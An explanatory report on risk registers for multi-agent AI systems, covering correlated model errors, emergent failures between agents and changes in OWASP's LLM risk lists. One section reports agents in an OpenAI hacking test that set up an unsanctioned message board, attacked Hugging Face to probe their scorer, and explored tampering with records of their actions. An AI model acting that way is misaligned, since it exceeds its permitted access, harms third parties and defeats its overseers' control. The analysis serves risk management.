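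A simple improvement is to rescore the remaining fixes after each choice. In the overlap example, the company buys A, finds that B would now add nothing, and buys C. This method is called greedy because it always takes the best next step without looking further ahead.

Picking the fix with the highest score and then rescoring the rest doesn't always find the best set. Suppose a company can make two fixes. Fixes X and Y each remove 50 units of risk and don't overlap, while fix Z removes 51, of which 25 overlap with X and 26 with Y. The company picks Z first because it has the highest score. X then adds only 25, for a total of 76, while X and Y together would have removed 100.

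There is a limit to how badly this can turn out. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that if benefits only ever overlap and all fixes cost the same, the greedy method achieves at least 63% of the best possible result. The reasoning is short. Suppose that the best set contains k fixes. At any stage, adding that whole set would close the gap between what the company has achieved and the best result. Since benefits overlap, the k fixes scored separately must add up to at least as much as they achieve together, so at least one of them closes 1/k of the gap. The greedy method takes that fix or a better one. After k choices, the remaining gap is at most

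(1 − 1/k)^k

of the best result. That is 25% for two fixes, and however large k becomes it stays below 1/e, or about 37%.

The same reasoning explains why re-scoring doesn't help with the two open routes. Scored separately, the two closures add up to 0 instead of at least 80, so the step that guarantees progress fails. When the company scores everything again after buying the unrelated fix, closing either route alone still scores 0. The method can miss almost the entire benefit and isn't guaranteed to capture any minimum percentage of it.

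The company could put both routes in one row, with one fix that closes both, but somebody has to notice the connection first. For a list of ten fixes, a team could go through all 45 pairs and ask whether making both fixes is worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. That would take an afternoon and catch both of the simple cases here, although it could miss an attacker with three routes.

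Re-scoring by expected loss doesn't reveal the danger of a common cause either, because a common cause doesn't change the expected loss. The company would have to score each fix by something like its effect on the chance of three or more failures, which requires knowing how strongly the failures are correlated.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the broadest measurements. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to calculate how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

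| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models choosing at random would agree less often on Hugging Face than on HELM because most Hugging Face questions have ten options, compared with four on HELM. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have by chance.

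Some similarities between models were hard to foresee. On about 22% of all questions, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. A company that bought one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

The researchers also estimated the effects of shared origins and accuracy. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added 2.2 points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added more than 5. The features they tested explained about a third to three-fifths of the variation among pairs of models, so a buyer who knows a model's developer and accuracy still can't predict very precisely which models will err alike.

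These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong. The payment company's checkers, however, either object to a draft or don't, so two checkers that miss a fraud have always made the same mistake. The company needs to know how often both miss it.

A hiring simulation in the same study comes closer to that. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, expected if the firms had ranked people at random. This comparison exaggerates the problem, though, because some applicants were presumably unsuitable, and twenty perfect recruiters would have rejected them too.

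*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how closely forecasting errors correlate across three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. The error is the probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so a forecast of 70% for something that didn't happen has an error of 0.7. Across pairs of models, the correlation between errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77.

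Correlation reduces the value of asking more models. If N forecasters have equally large errors and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as good as that of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With three models and a correlation of 0.77, this gives about 1.2. Spiro puts it at about 1.3, and on either figure the second and third models add very little.

Some of the questions closed as early as 2019, so the models might have learned the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions, or 27.1%, on which all three models were almost certain and correct. Without them, the average correlation was slightly higher, at 0.78. This check would miss questions whose answers only one or two of the models had learned, but such questions would probably make the models' errors less alike. Leaked answers are therefore unlikely to explain the correlation.

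The way Spiro defines an error is a bigger problem. If two forecasters both say 30% for every question, and 30% of the events happen, their errors will be identical and have a correlation of 1. Yet neither forecaster is biased, and some of the correlation arises only because both were surprised by the same outcomes. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research that didn't use the same 568 questions.

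Computer programs are easier to judge because each one passes or fails a given test. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. They wanted to know whether several programs that vote on an answer would be more reliable than one. Voting is an old idea in safety engineering, and it works best when programs fail independently. The researchers compared the actual number of shared failures with the number expected by chance. For example, if one program fails 6 of 30 tests and another fails 5, chance alone would give 6 × 5 / 30 = 1 shared failure.

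On ordinary tests, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did. Voting among five programs increased reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

Different prompts made almost no difference to which tests the programs failed. The payment company's three agents may differ only in their instructions. Writing code is a different task from checking invoices, but the result gives the company little reason to think that rewording a prompt will make agents running on the same model err independently.

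### The dispute over baselines

All these studies compare how models behave with how they would behave if their errors were unrelated, and researchers have to decide what "unrelated" means. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that this decision can determine the result. This is notable because Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the 2025 study of the two leaderboards.

Two models can fail on the same questions simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose both models get every easy question right and independently fail 40% of the hard ones. If half the questions are hard, each model is wrong 20% of the time. Multiplying the two rates predicts that both will be wrong on 4% of questions (0.2 × 0.2), but both are actually wrong on 8% (half of 0.4 × 0.4). The models fail together twice as often as predicted, but a baseline that accounted for difficulty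 would show no excess.

Jo and colleagues added difficulty to the baseline with a method from educational testing, item response theory. In its basic form, the probability that a model gets an item right is

Φ(aθ + d),

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the item is, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. To capture which wrong answers models chose, the researchers treated each answer option as a separate item. They then looked for any correlation that the formula left unexplained.

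Most of the excess correlation disappeared on the HELM data, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. It also shrank on the Hugging Face data. These results suggest that much of the similarity earlier researchers found could come from models succeeding on the same easy questions and failing on the same hard ones.

But allowing for difficulty can also hide a real common cause. Researchers can't know in advance how hard a question is for a language model, so they have to estimate it from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues fitted their baseline to OpenAI's models alone, those models seemed uncorrelated, although they probably share much of their design and training. A question they all got wrong looked hard. The correlation among OpenAI's models appeared as the researchers added models from other companies, some of which got such questions right.

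This problem has no purely statistical solution. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can make any pattern of joint errors look independent. They advise researchers to justify their choice of models and questions, decide on theoretical grounds what a baseline may explain away, and compare several reasonable baselines. If the results differ, researchers should look for the reason.

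Jo and colleagues followed their own advice and got different answers for the two leaderboards. The HELM models varied too little to show whether they lacked a shared weakness or all had the same one. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that matched their origins, such as the model family or the contributor, better than they matched the subjects the models were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the correlation among the Hugging Face models is real.

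A later study with a stricter baseline also found an excess. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, asked 38 models every question from ten benchmarks five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs still averaged roughly 0.09 to 0.17, depending on how similar the two models were.

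This rules out one innocent explanation, that a few very tempting wrong answers fooled every model. It doesn't fully answer the objection about difficulty, because the baseline still calculates the chance that both models are wrong from their overall error rates. Two models that fail on the same hard questions would exceed that baseline, as in the example with 4% and 8%.

### The size of the risk and the choice of remedy

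For a company with money at stake, the choice of baseline matters less than the dispute suggests. In that example, both models are wrong at once on 8% of questions, whatever the reason. A risk register that multiplies 0.2 by 0.2 and enters 4% gives half the true rate, even if the models' errors are independent after adjusting for question difficulty.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models, most of them small, to estimate quantities that people can only work out roughly. They collected 2.5 million answers to 529 questions. They formed teams of up to 30 copies of one model and averaged the members' answers on a logarithmic scale to get each team's answer.

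Teammates' errors were practically uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03, once the researchers allowed for a model's average error on each question and for differences between runs. Yet a team of 30 copies reduced the error of a single copy by a median of only 1.7%, because all 30 were wrong in the same direction on the same questions, and averaging can't remove a shared error. If the copies had also been free of bias on each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%.

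Letting the copies discuss their answers didn't help much either. Three rounds of debate cut the disagreement within teams by 93% but left the shared error unchanged. The agents in this experiment became more alike without becoming much more accurate, so a manager who saw five of them converge on one answer might be wrongly reassured.

The reason for a correlation matters when a company chooses a remedy. If two checkers miss the same frauds because their shared model has a blind spot, a different model may catch them. If the frauds are hard for any model to spot from the invoice alone, the company needs information from elsewhere, such as a phone call to the supplier.

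Results for mixed teams suggest that both causes are at work. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that combining five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than the best single-model team. Tieman and Markou offer a possible way to choose which models to combine. They measured how much structure two models' ordinary writing shared by how well a compression program could shrink the texts together. The pairs that differed most by this measure had about half the excess of shared errors that the most similar pairs had. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers showed no such pattern. Nobody has yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a whole system more reliable.

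In their theoretical paper *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors that come from chance events during training from errors that come from the data. Training a model again can provide a useful second opinion on the first kind, but it can't do much about the second, because every new model learns from the same incomplete examples.

Suppose one supplier in 1,000 has an unusual but legitimate kind of invoice. A random sample of 1,000 suppliers has a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and every model trained on a sample without them may reject those invoices. With 5,000 suppliers, the chance falls to 0.7%. The theory covers simple yes-or-no classifiers, so it gives no figures for large language models, but it suggests that three models trained on similar data may all fail to learn the same rare case.

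### When every model is wrong

Most studies report correlations between pairs of models, which don't show how often a larger group fails at once. That rate matters because, as Chen (2026) shows in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, a system that must choose one of its models' answers, by a vote or any other method, will be wrong whenever all the models are wrong.

Individual and pairwise failure rates do not determine how often three models all fail together. Suppose each of three models is wrong on half the questions, and each pair is wrong together on exactly 25%. These rates fit at least three cases. If the models fail independently, all three are wrong on 12.5% of questions. If the number of wrong models is always one or three, all three are wrong on 25%. If the number is always zero or two, the three are never all wrong on the same question.

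Chen's explanation for large joint failures is a simple form of common cause. With probability π, a question defeats every model. Otherwise, each model is wrong independently with probability α. The chance that all m models are wrong is then

π + (1 − π)αᵐ.

If π is 1% and α is 10%, three models all fail on about 1.1% of questions and ten models on about 1.0%. Without the common cause, the chance that all fail would be one in a thousand for three models and one in ten billion for ten. Adding models soon stops helping because it reduces only the second term.

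Chen tested 67 AI models from 21 providers, including some of the strongest available in June 2026. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of AI models predicted 2.1%. All 18 models tested on difficult programming problems failed on the same 5 of 63. These counts are small, and a few mistakes in the answer key would also make it look as if every model had failed, so the finding that shared failures were more common than predicted is more trustworthy than the size of the difference.

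The question format made a large difference. Among 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of them and had models write their own answers, every model failed on the same 10. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually guess right. Multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore make joint failure look rarer than it would be in open-ended work, which includes much of what companies want agents to do.

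The payment company would do better to measure joint failure directly than to infer it from published correlations. It could give all three agents the same fake invoices and count how many get past all three. If none of 300 did, the company could be about 95% confident that the true rate of joint failure was below 1%, provided its fakes resembled the ones fraudsters will send.

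## Failures that arise between components

Even if the payment company measures how often its agents are wrong together, it can lose money to an emergent failure, in which every agent follows its instructions. Reviewing how each part of the system could fail is unlikely to reveal such a failure.

### A wrong payment with no faulty agent

Suppose the three agents have these instructions:

- The drafting agent copies the bank details from the invoice, compares its copy with the original, and marks the account "confirmed" if they match.
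- The first checker approves a draft if the amount matches a purchase order and the account is either on file or marked "confirmed".
- The second checker looks for duplicate invoices and unusual amounts, and leaves bank details to the first.

A fraudster who knows about a real order sends an invoice for the right amount with a different account number. The drafting agent copies the number and marks the account "confirmed". The person who wrote its instructions used that word to mean that the number had been copied accurately, but the person who wrote the first checker's instructions thought it meant that someone had phoned the supplier. The first checker approves the draft, the second finds nothing unusual, and the company pays the fraudster.

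A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of the three agents would probably list misread account numbers, missed mismatches and missed duplicates, but none of these occurred. Using three different base models would not have prevented the failure either, unless one of them was capable enough to flag a problem with its instructions.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a Gradient Institute guide, gives a similar example. After a power cut, one agent reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is out of immediate danger but still fragile. A second agent, which writes public announcements, takes this to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power as normal, so demand surges and the power fails again.

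The ambiguous word is an ordinary design fault. Once someone has noticed it, the company can record it in one row of its register, and renaming the label takes almost no work. But it is hard to notice, because each set of instructions makes sense when read alone. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) say in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that organisations currently hand individual parts of a workflow to agents in isolation. The two people who wrote the instructions may therefore never have compared them.

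### The number of combinations

A list could include combinations of risks as well as single ones, but there are too many combinations to include them all. A list of n risks has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more, since 2ⁿ counts every subset, including the empty one and the n single risks.

| Entries | Pairs | Combinations of three | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
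| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 |
| 14 | 91 | 364 | 16,369 |
| 34 | 561 | 5,984 | about 17 billion |

At ten minutes each, an analyst could review 45 pairs in a working day and 1,013 combinations in about four weeks. But the result would be too long to serve as a top-ten list, and making the entries more precise would soon make a full review infeasible.

These totals overstate the work, because most combinations are harmless or add nothing to the separate risks. But they also leave out cases, because the same two risks can combine in several ways and the order in which they occur may matter. The "confirmed" payment isn't a combination of listed faults, so an analyst could work through all 1,013 combinations and still miss it.

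### Faults that developers report

For *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026), Shah, Morovati and colleagues collected 13,602 resolved bug reports and code fixes from 40 open-source AI agent projects. They read a sample of 385 by hand and identified 34 types of fault, 12 kinds of symptom and 12 root causes.

The most common root cause Shah and colleagues found was a mismatch in data formats, which accounted for 101 of the 361 in their table. Typically, one component passes loosely structured data, such as text from a language model, to another that needs a strict format. In one project, a function returned nothing where the next step needed a set of values, and the program crashed. The second most common cause, with 79 cases, was a change in outside software that a project relied on. Shah and colleagues conclude that failures often start at the boundaries between components that change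 independently.

They also looked for links between faults, symptoms and causes, and measured each link by its "confidence", the share of cases with one feature that also had the other. Of the 28 faults that showed up as installation errors, 26 came from changes in outside software, a confidence of 93%. Of the 24 in which an agent behaved oddly, 12 came from trouble keeping track of the system's state, a confidence of 50%. Such links help a developer guess where to look, but they don't establish what caused what. Some are close to true by definition, like the link between faulty display code and errors on the screen.

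Only six of the 385 faults involved poor coordination between processes running at the same time. This does not show that failures between agents are rare, because developers tend to report crashes and error messages, and the "confirmed" payment would produce neither. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of tests for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without a clear error signal. Also, 234 of the faults came from frameworks, the general-purpose software on which companies build their agents, and only 37 came from finished applications, where conflicts between one company's own instructions would appear.

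Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 developers. Most (83.8%) said the categories covered the faults they had encountered, but some wanted more on coordination between agents.

### Failures in teams of agents

Researchers find more of the silent failures when they read traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had experts read about 150 traces and derived a set of 14 failure modes called MAST. The modes fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents (such as one ignoring what another told it), and inadequate checking of results. The researchers then labelled 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, mostly with a language model.

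The failures in those traces are observed, but their exact frequencies depend on the judge. *MAESTRO* found that different judges could disagree about why the same run failed. Cemri and colleagues also conjecture that better models alone won't solve the problem. They don't claim their list of 14 failure modes is complete, and *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a failure that fits none of them cleanly, in which agents seeking consensus settled on a midpoint.

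Frequency is a poor guide to which of these modes matter. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that investigate technical problems. With one model, agents repeated steps in 71% of failed runs and 59% of successful ones. Incorrect verification occurred in 66% of failed runs but only 14% of successful ones. A list ordered by frequency would put repetition first, although incorrect verification is a much better sign that a run will fail.

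*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly what interaction adds by comparing 3,211 failed debates with a sample of 500 successful ones. Teams of agents debated questions in medicine, finance, programming and other fields.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 35% | 35% |
| Errors in using tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
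| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Sticking to a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Of the successful debates, 91.2% contained at least one error. Counting reasoning errors would not have separated successful debates from failed ones, because these errors were equally common in both. The main difference was in what the group did after a mistake. Some of this difference follows by definition, since a debate that ends with a wrong answer has failed to correct something, but that doesn't explain the equal rates of reasoning errors.

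Pitre and colleagues found no significant fall in failures when they increased the team from three to seven agents. Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. All the agents ran on open-weight models, some of them small, so the rates may differ for the strongest current models.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run on more recent commercial models and work for different people or organisations. In more than 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues never saw an agent go back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. When agents wrongly said they couldn't do something, as one did about fetching web pages, the others accepted this and stopped trying. The paper describes 20 failure modes, some of which have no counterpart in MAST because they involve private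 information or conflicting interests. If a supplier's agent told the payment company's agent that the supplier's bank account had changed, these results suggest that the payment company's agent would accept the claim unless the system forced a check.

### Observed and conjectured failure modes

Reid and colleagues proposed six failure modes for multi-agent systems controlled by one organisation. They illustrated the modes with invented cases, so the list was largely conjecture at first, but researchers have since observed several of the mechanisms.

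| Proposed failure mode | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | One agent's mistake becomes the starting point for the next | Observed: Shekkizhar and colleagues saw false claims spread unchecked |
| Communication failures | Agents lose or misread information when they exchange messages | Observed: MAST includes several kinds |
| Monoculture collapse | Agents on similar models share blind spots | Shared errors observed; the collapse of a whole working system is conjectured |
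| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors | Observed: Pitre and colleagues often saw agents agree too early |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what the others know or will do | Partly observed: Shekkizhar and colleagues saw agents ask others about files that only the asker had |
| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursuing separate targets harm the shared goal | Conjectured within a single organisation |

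In the mixed-motives example, one agent tries to keep a shop's products in stock while another tries to limit the cash tied up in inventory. The second agent starts requiring approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The shop loses its bulk discounts, though both agents are meeting their targets. The example is plausible, and human departments do similar things, but it isn't evidence of how often AI agents will behave this way.

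*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) applies the same kind of reasoning to whole sectors. For example, agents trading electricity might learn to keep prices high without explicit agreement. The paper's risks come from scenarios and earlier literature, so most of them are also conjecture.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 involved far more agents than these experiments. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's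 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know they were doing so.

Several of the conditions behind the attack would have looked minor on their own. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents shared an internal service that wasn't designed to prevent its users from communicating. They also believed the automatic scorer would check how they reached their answers, although OpenAI hadn't included that check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

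The group also did things that its members probably couldn't have done alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Their recorded reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help their peers. Testing one agent at a time would not have shown how it would behave among hundreds of others.

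Unlike the agents in the "confirmed" payment, which all followed their instructions, the agents in the break-in misbehaved. Their interaction made the misbehaviour more widespread and more capable.

It is uncertain how much more capable coordination made the agents. METR says it is hard to tell how much of it helped them and how much distracted them. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at one week of activity, and couldn't run the main model involved. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. The numbers are good enough to show that large-scale coordination took place, but not to show what a smaller group, or one that communicated less, would have done.

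### Whether the Agentic Top 10 foresaw it

Seven months earlier, OWASP's expert-written list for agents had included insecure inter-agent communication, cascading failures and rogue agents. All three names fit the incident, "rogue agents" especially, because Sotiropoulos and colleagues had described rogue agents in terms of "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and many of the agents at OpenAI explored ways to tamper with records of their actions.

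The list worked well as a way of raising awareness. A security team that took the three entries seriously had good reason to limit what agents could reach, watch for unexpected contact between them, and prepare a way to stop them all at once, even if it couldn't foresee exactly how events would unfold. Those precautions make sense whatever the agents are planning.

It did less well as a description of what could happen. Sotiropoulos and colleagues illustrated insecure communication with forged messages that misdirect groups of agents, and illustrated cascades with false signals that spread through automated systems. In July, the problems came largely from genuine messages containing useful information, sent between agents that should not have been in contact. Protecting known channels against forgery does not prevent agents from communicating through channels nobody knows about.

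The three entries are also only one of 120 possible combinations of three, and they ranked seventh, eighth and tenth. Nothing in the order suggested that they might be more dangerous together than the entries at the top. The categories are so broad that almost any serious incident involving several agents would fit at least one of them, so a match is weak evidence of foresight.

The details still surprised people who had thought about such risks for years. A member of the LessWrong forum's team, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wrote that the broad pattern had been predicted long ago, but had not expected agents to recruit others that had nearly used up their budgets. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators also wrote about being surprised. The list deserves credit for its warning, but a reader in December 2025 could have agreed with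 every entry without thinking of a scenario much like this one.

### Interaction entries and matrices

The simplest fix is to add entries for dangerous combinations, such as "misbehaving agents coordinate through an unintended channel". This works for combinations that someone has already identified, but each one displaces another risk from a top-ten list.

A more systematic option is an interaction matrix, which lists the same risks down the side and along the top. In each cell, the team records whether the risk in that row makes the one in that column more likely. One risk can make another more likely without the reverse being true, so each pair needs two cells, and ten risks need 90.

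This can change a likelihood dramatically. Suppose the payment company puts the chance that a fraudster fools the drafting agent at 10% a year, the chance of a false account number in a supplier's record at 4%, and the chance that the checkers approve a bad draft at 5%. Multiplying these as if they were independent gives 0.02% for all three. But a fooled drafting agent may have a 30% chance of saving a false number, and the checkers may have a 50% chance of approving a draft because it matches the false record. The chance of the whole sequence is then

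0.10 × 0.30 × 0.50 = 1.5% a year,

which is 75 times as high.

Most companies would have to guess the 30% and the 50%. Pitre and colleagues came close to measuring such a matrix by recording which errors followed which in failed debates. After agreeing too early, agents ignored a correction 16.5% of the time, 1.62 times the rate at comparable points in other debates. They ignored a tool's result 11.6% of the time, 2.79 times the comparable rate. Ignored corrections were also followed by premature agreement, so the influence may run both ways. These figures don't prove that one error triggered the other, because a hard question could produce both.

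A matrix of pairs can't represent every interaction. The "confirmed" payment needed three conditions at once: a misleading label, a first checker that relied on it, and a second checker that ignored bank details. The company could therefore fill in every cell correctly and still miss the problem.

The Hugging Face break-in seems easier to catch with a matrix, since "rogue agents" and "inter-agent communication" are an obvious pair to consider, and a team considering them would ask what misbehaving agents could do together. But OpenAI meant these agents to be isolated, so a team working from the intended design might well have marked the cell "not applicable". To fill it in correctly, the team would have had to test whether the agents could communicate.

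### Causal maps

Managers of large projects had a similar problem with their risk registers long before AI agents existed. Ackermann, Eden and colleagues, who had worked on several projects with massive cost overruns, point out in *Systemic risk assessment* that registers don't account for one risk making others worse, or for a group of risks being more serious than the sum of its members. In *Systemic risk elicitation*, Ackermann, Howick and colleagues (2014) describe how managers can build a causal map with a wide range of the people involved in a project. Arrows on the map lead from each event to the events it makes more likely. *The risk systemicity questionnaire* adapts the idea for cities, as part of a project with seven in Europe.

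A causal map can hold the same information as a matrix, but it makes long chains and loops much easier to see. Suppose the payment company's checkers raise so many false alarms that staff stop phoning suppliers when an alarm is raised. More frauds then get through, so the company makes the checkers stricter, and they raise even more false alarms. In a register, "too many false alarms" would probably look like a minor nuisance.

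The effect of a loop depends on how much of the original problem comes back each time round. If 100 extra false alarms eventually lead to another 60, those lead to 36 more, and so on. The total is

100 / (1 − 0.6) = 250.

If each round added at least as many alarms as the one before, the total would keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it.

Building the map may be more useful than the finished drawing. If the two people who understood "confirmed" differently had to agree on an arrow from "account confirmed" to "payment approved", they might notice the difference within minutes. They probably wouldn't notice it by scoring risks alone.

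However, a causal map includes only the links people think of, and a map with hundreds of links is hard to read. The evidence for causal maps is also weaker than the argument for using them. Ackermann and colleagues describe a process that helps managers understand how risks interact, but the best evidence would come from comparing losses on similar projects, some managed with maps and others with ordinary risk registers.

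The payment company's system is small enough that a map would take little effort, so it is worth trying anyway. The company could draw it with everyone who wrote instructions for an agent, then run invoices through the whole system to test the most worrying paths. It still wouldn't know what share of the possible interactions it had covered because, as Huo and colleagues note, there is no widely accepted standard for how much of an agent system's behaviour tests should cover.

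## How lists age

A ranked risk list can go out of date in three ways. The order of importance can change, an entry can change meaning but keep its name, and companies can start using a class of system the list was not written for. The payment company could meet all three within a couple of years, for instance if it copied OWASP's order into its register, cited an entry that OWASP later redefined, and added two checking agents to its single model.

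### Changes in order

OWASP has published three main editions of its list for LLM applications, in 2023, November 2024 (labelled 2025) and August 2026. All ten entries of the 2025 edition have successors in the 2026 edition if Hidden Context Exposure counts as a continuation of System Prompt Leakage. Invicti treats the two as one entry, renamed and expanded.

| Entry | 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Difference | Difference squared |
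|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Hidden context exposure | 8 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
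| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns these differences into one number. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The squared differences add up to 58, so for n = 10 entries it is

1 − 6 × 58 / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 348 / 990 = 0.65.

Kendall's tau is easier to interpret because it counts pairs. Ten entries make 45 pairs, and 12 of them swapped order between the editions. For example, improper output handling was above excessive agency in 2025 and below it in 2026. Tau is the number of pairs that kept their order minus the number that swapped, divided by the total:

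(33 − 12) / 45 = 0.47.

About a quarter of the pairwise judgments in the 2025 list had reversed within 21 months. Five of the 12 reversals involve a single entry, improper output handling, which fell from fifth to last. A company that only had money for the top five risks would have seen less change, since four of the five were the same in both lists. Treating Hidden Context Exposure as a new entry and comparing the other nine gives a similar result, with 9 of 36 pairs reversed and a tau of 0.50.

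Some of this movement may be due to OWASP's first use of incident data in 2026, rather than to changes in the risks or in anyone's opinion of them. Misinformation probably rose for this reason, because practitioners still put it near the bottom. If it had stayed ninth and the other entries had kept their 2026 order, 10 pairs would have swapped instead of 12, and tau would have been 0.56. Comparing the 2025 order with the order from the 2026 vote alone would be cleaner.

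The earlier revision suggests that changes in opinion alone can reorder a list considerably. HackerOne's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs 2025* compares the first list with the 2025 one. Eight entries appear in both, if Misinformation counts as the successor to Overreliance and Unbounded Consumption as the successor to Model Denial of Service. Among those eight, 10 of 28 pairs swapped order, for a tau of only 0.29, and OWASP used no incident data in either edition. But practitioners had little experience of these applications in 2023, so their opinions had more room to change.

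A risk can fall in rank without becoming less serious. Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that improper output handling dropped because everything above it became more urgent, "not because output handling got safe". The entry's scope even grew in 2026. A company that cut its spending on output handling because of the new rank would be mistaking a lower rank for a lower risk.

### Changes in meaning

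Rank correlations assume that the entries stay the same, but several of OWASP's have changed substantially. The 2023 definitions can serve as a baseline. When it announced the 2025 edition, OWASP (2024) described which entries it had widened and why, and Invicti covers the 2026 changes. SC Media adds that unbounded consumption includes using carefully chosen queries to copy a model, which the 2023 list covered under a separate entry, Model Theft.

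| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model Denial of Service: attackers slow a service down or run up its costs | Unbounded Consumption: also poor management of resources, and copying a model by querying it | Same name, with more emphasis on attacks that cost the attacker little and the victim a lot |
| Overreliance: people or systems depend on a model without oversight | Misinformation: mostly users who trust fluent but false answers | Same name, now also false output that triggers actions in other software |
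| An example under Prompt Injection: an attacker gets a model to repeat its system prompt | System Prompt Leakage: an entry of its own | Hidden Context Exposure: also tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and other hidden material |

Entry numbers are even less stable than names. "LLM07" meant Insecure Plugin Design in 2023 and System Prompt Leakage in 2025, and it means Misinformation in 2026. If the payment company's register lists "LLM07: addressed" without a year, a new risk manager could reasonably conclude that the company has dealt with false answers when it only secured a plugin.

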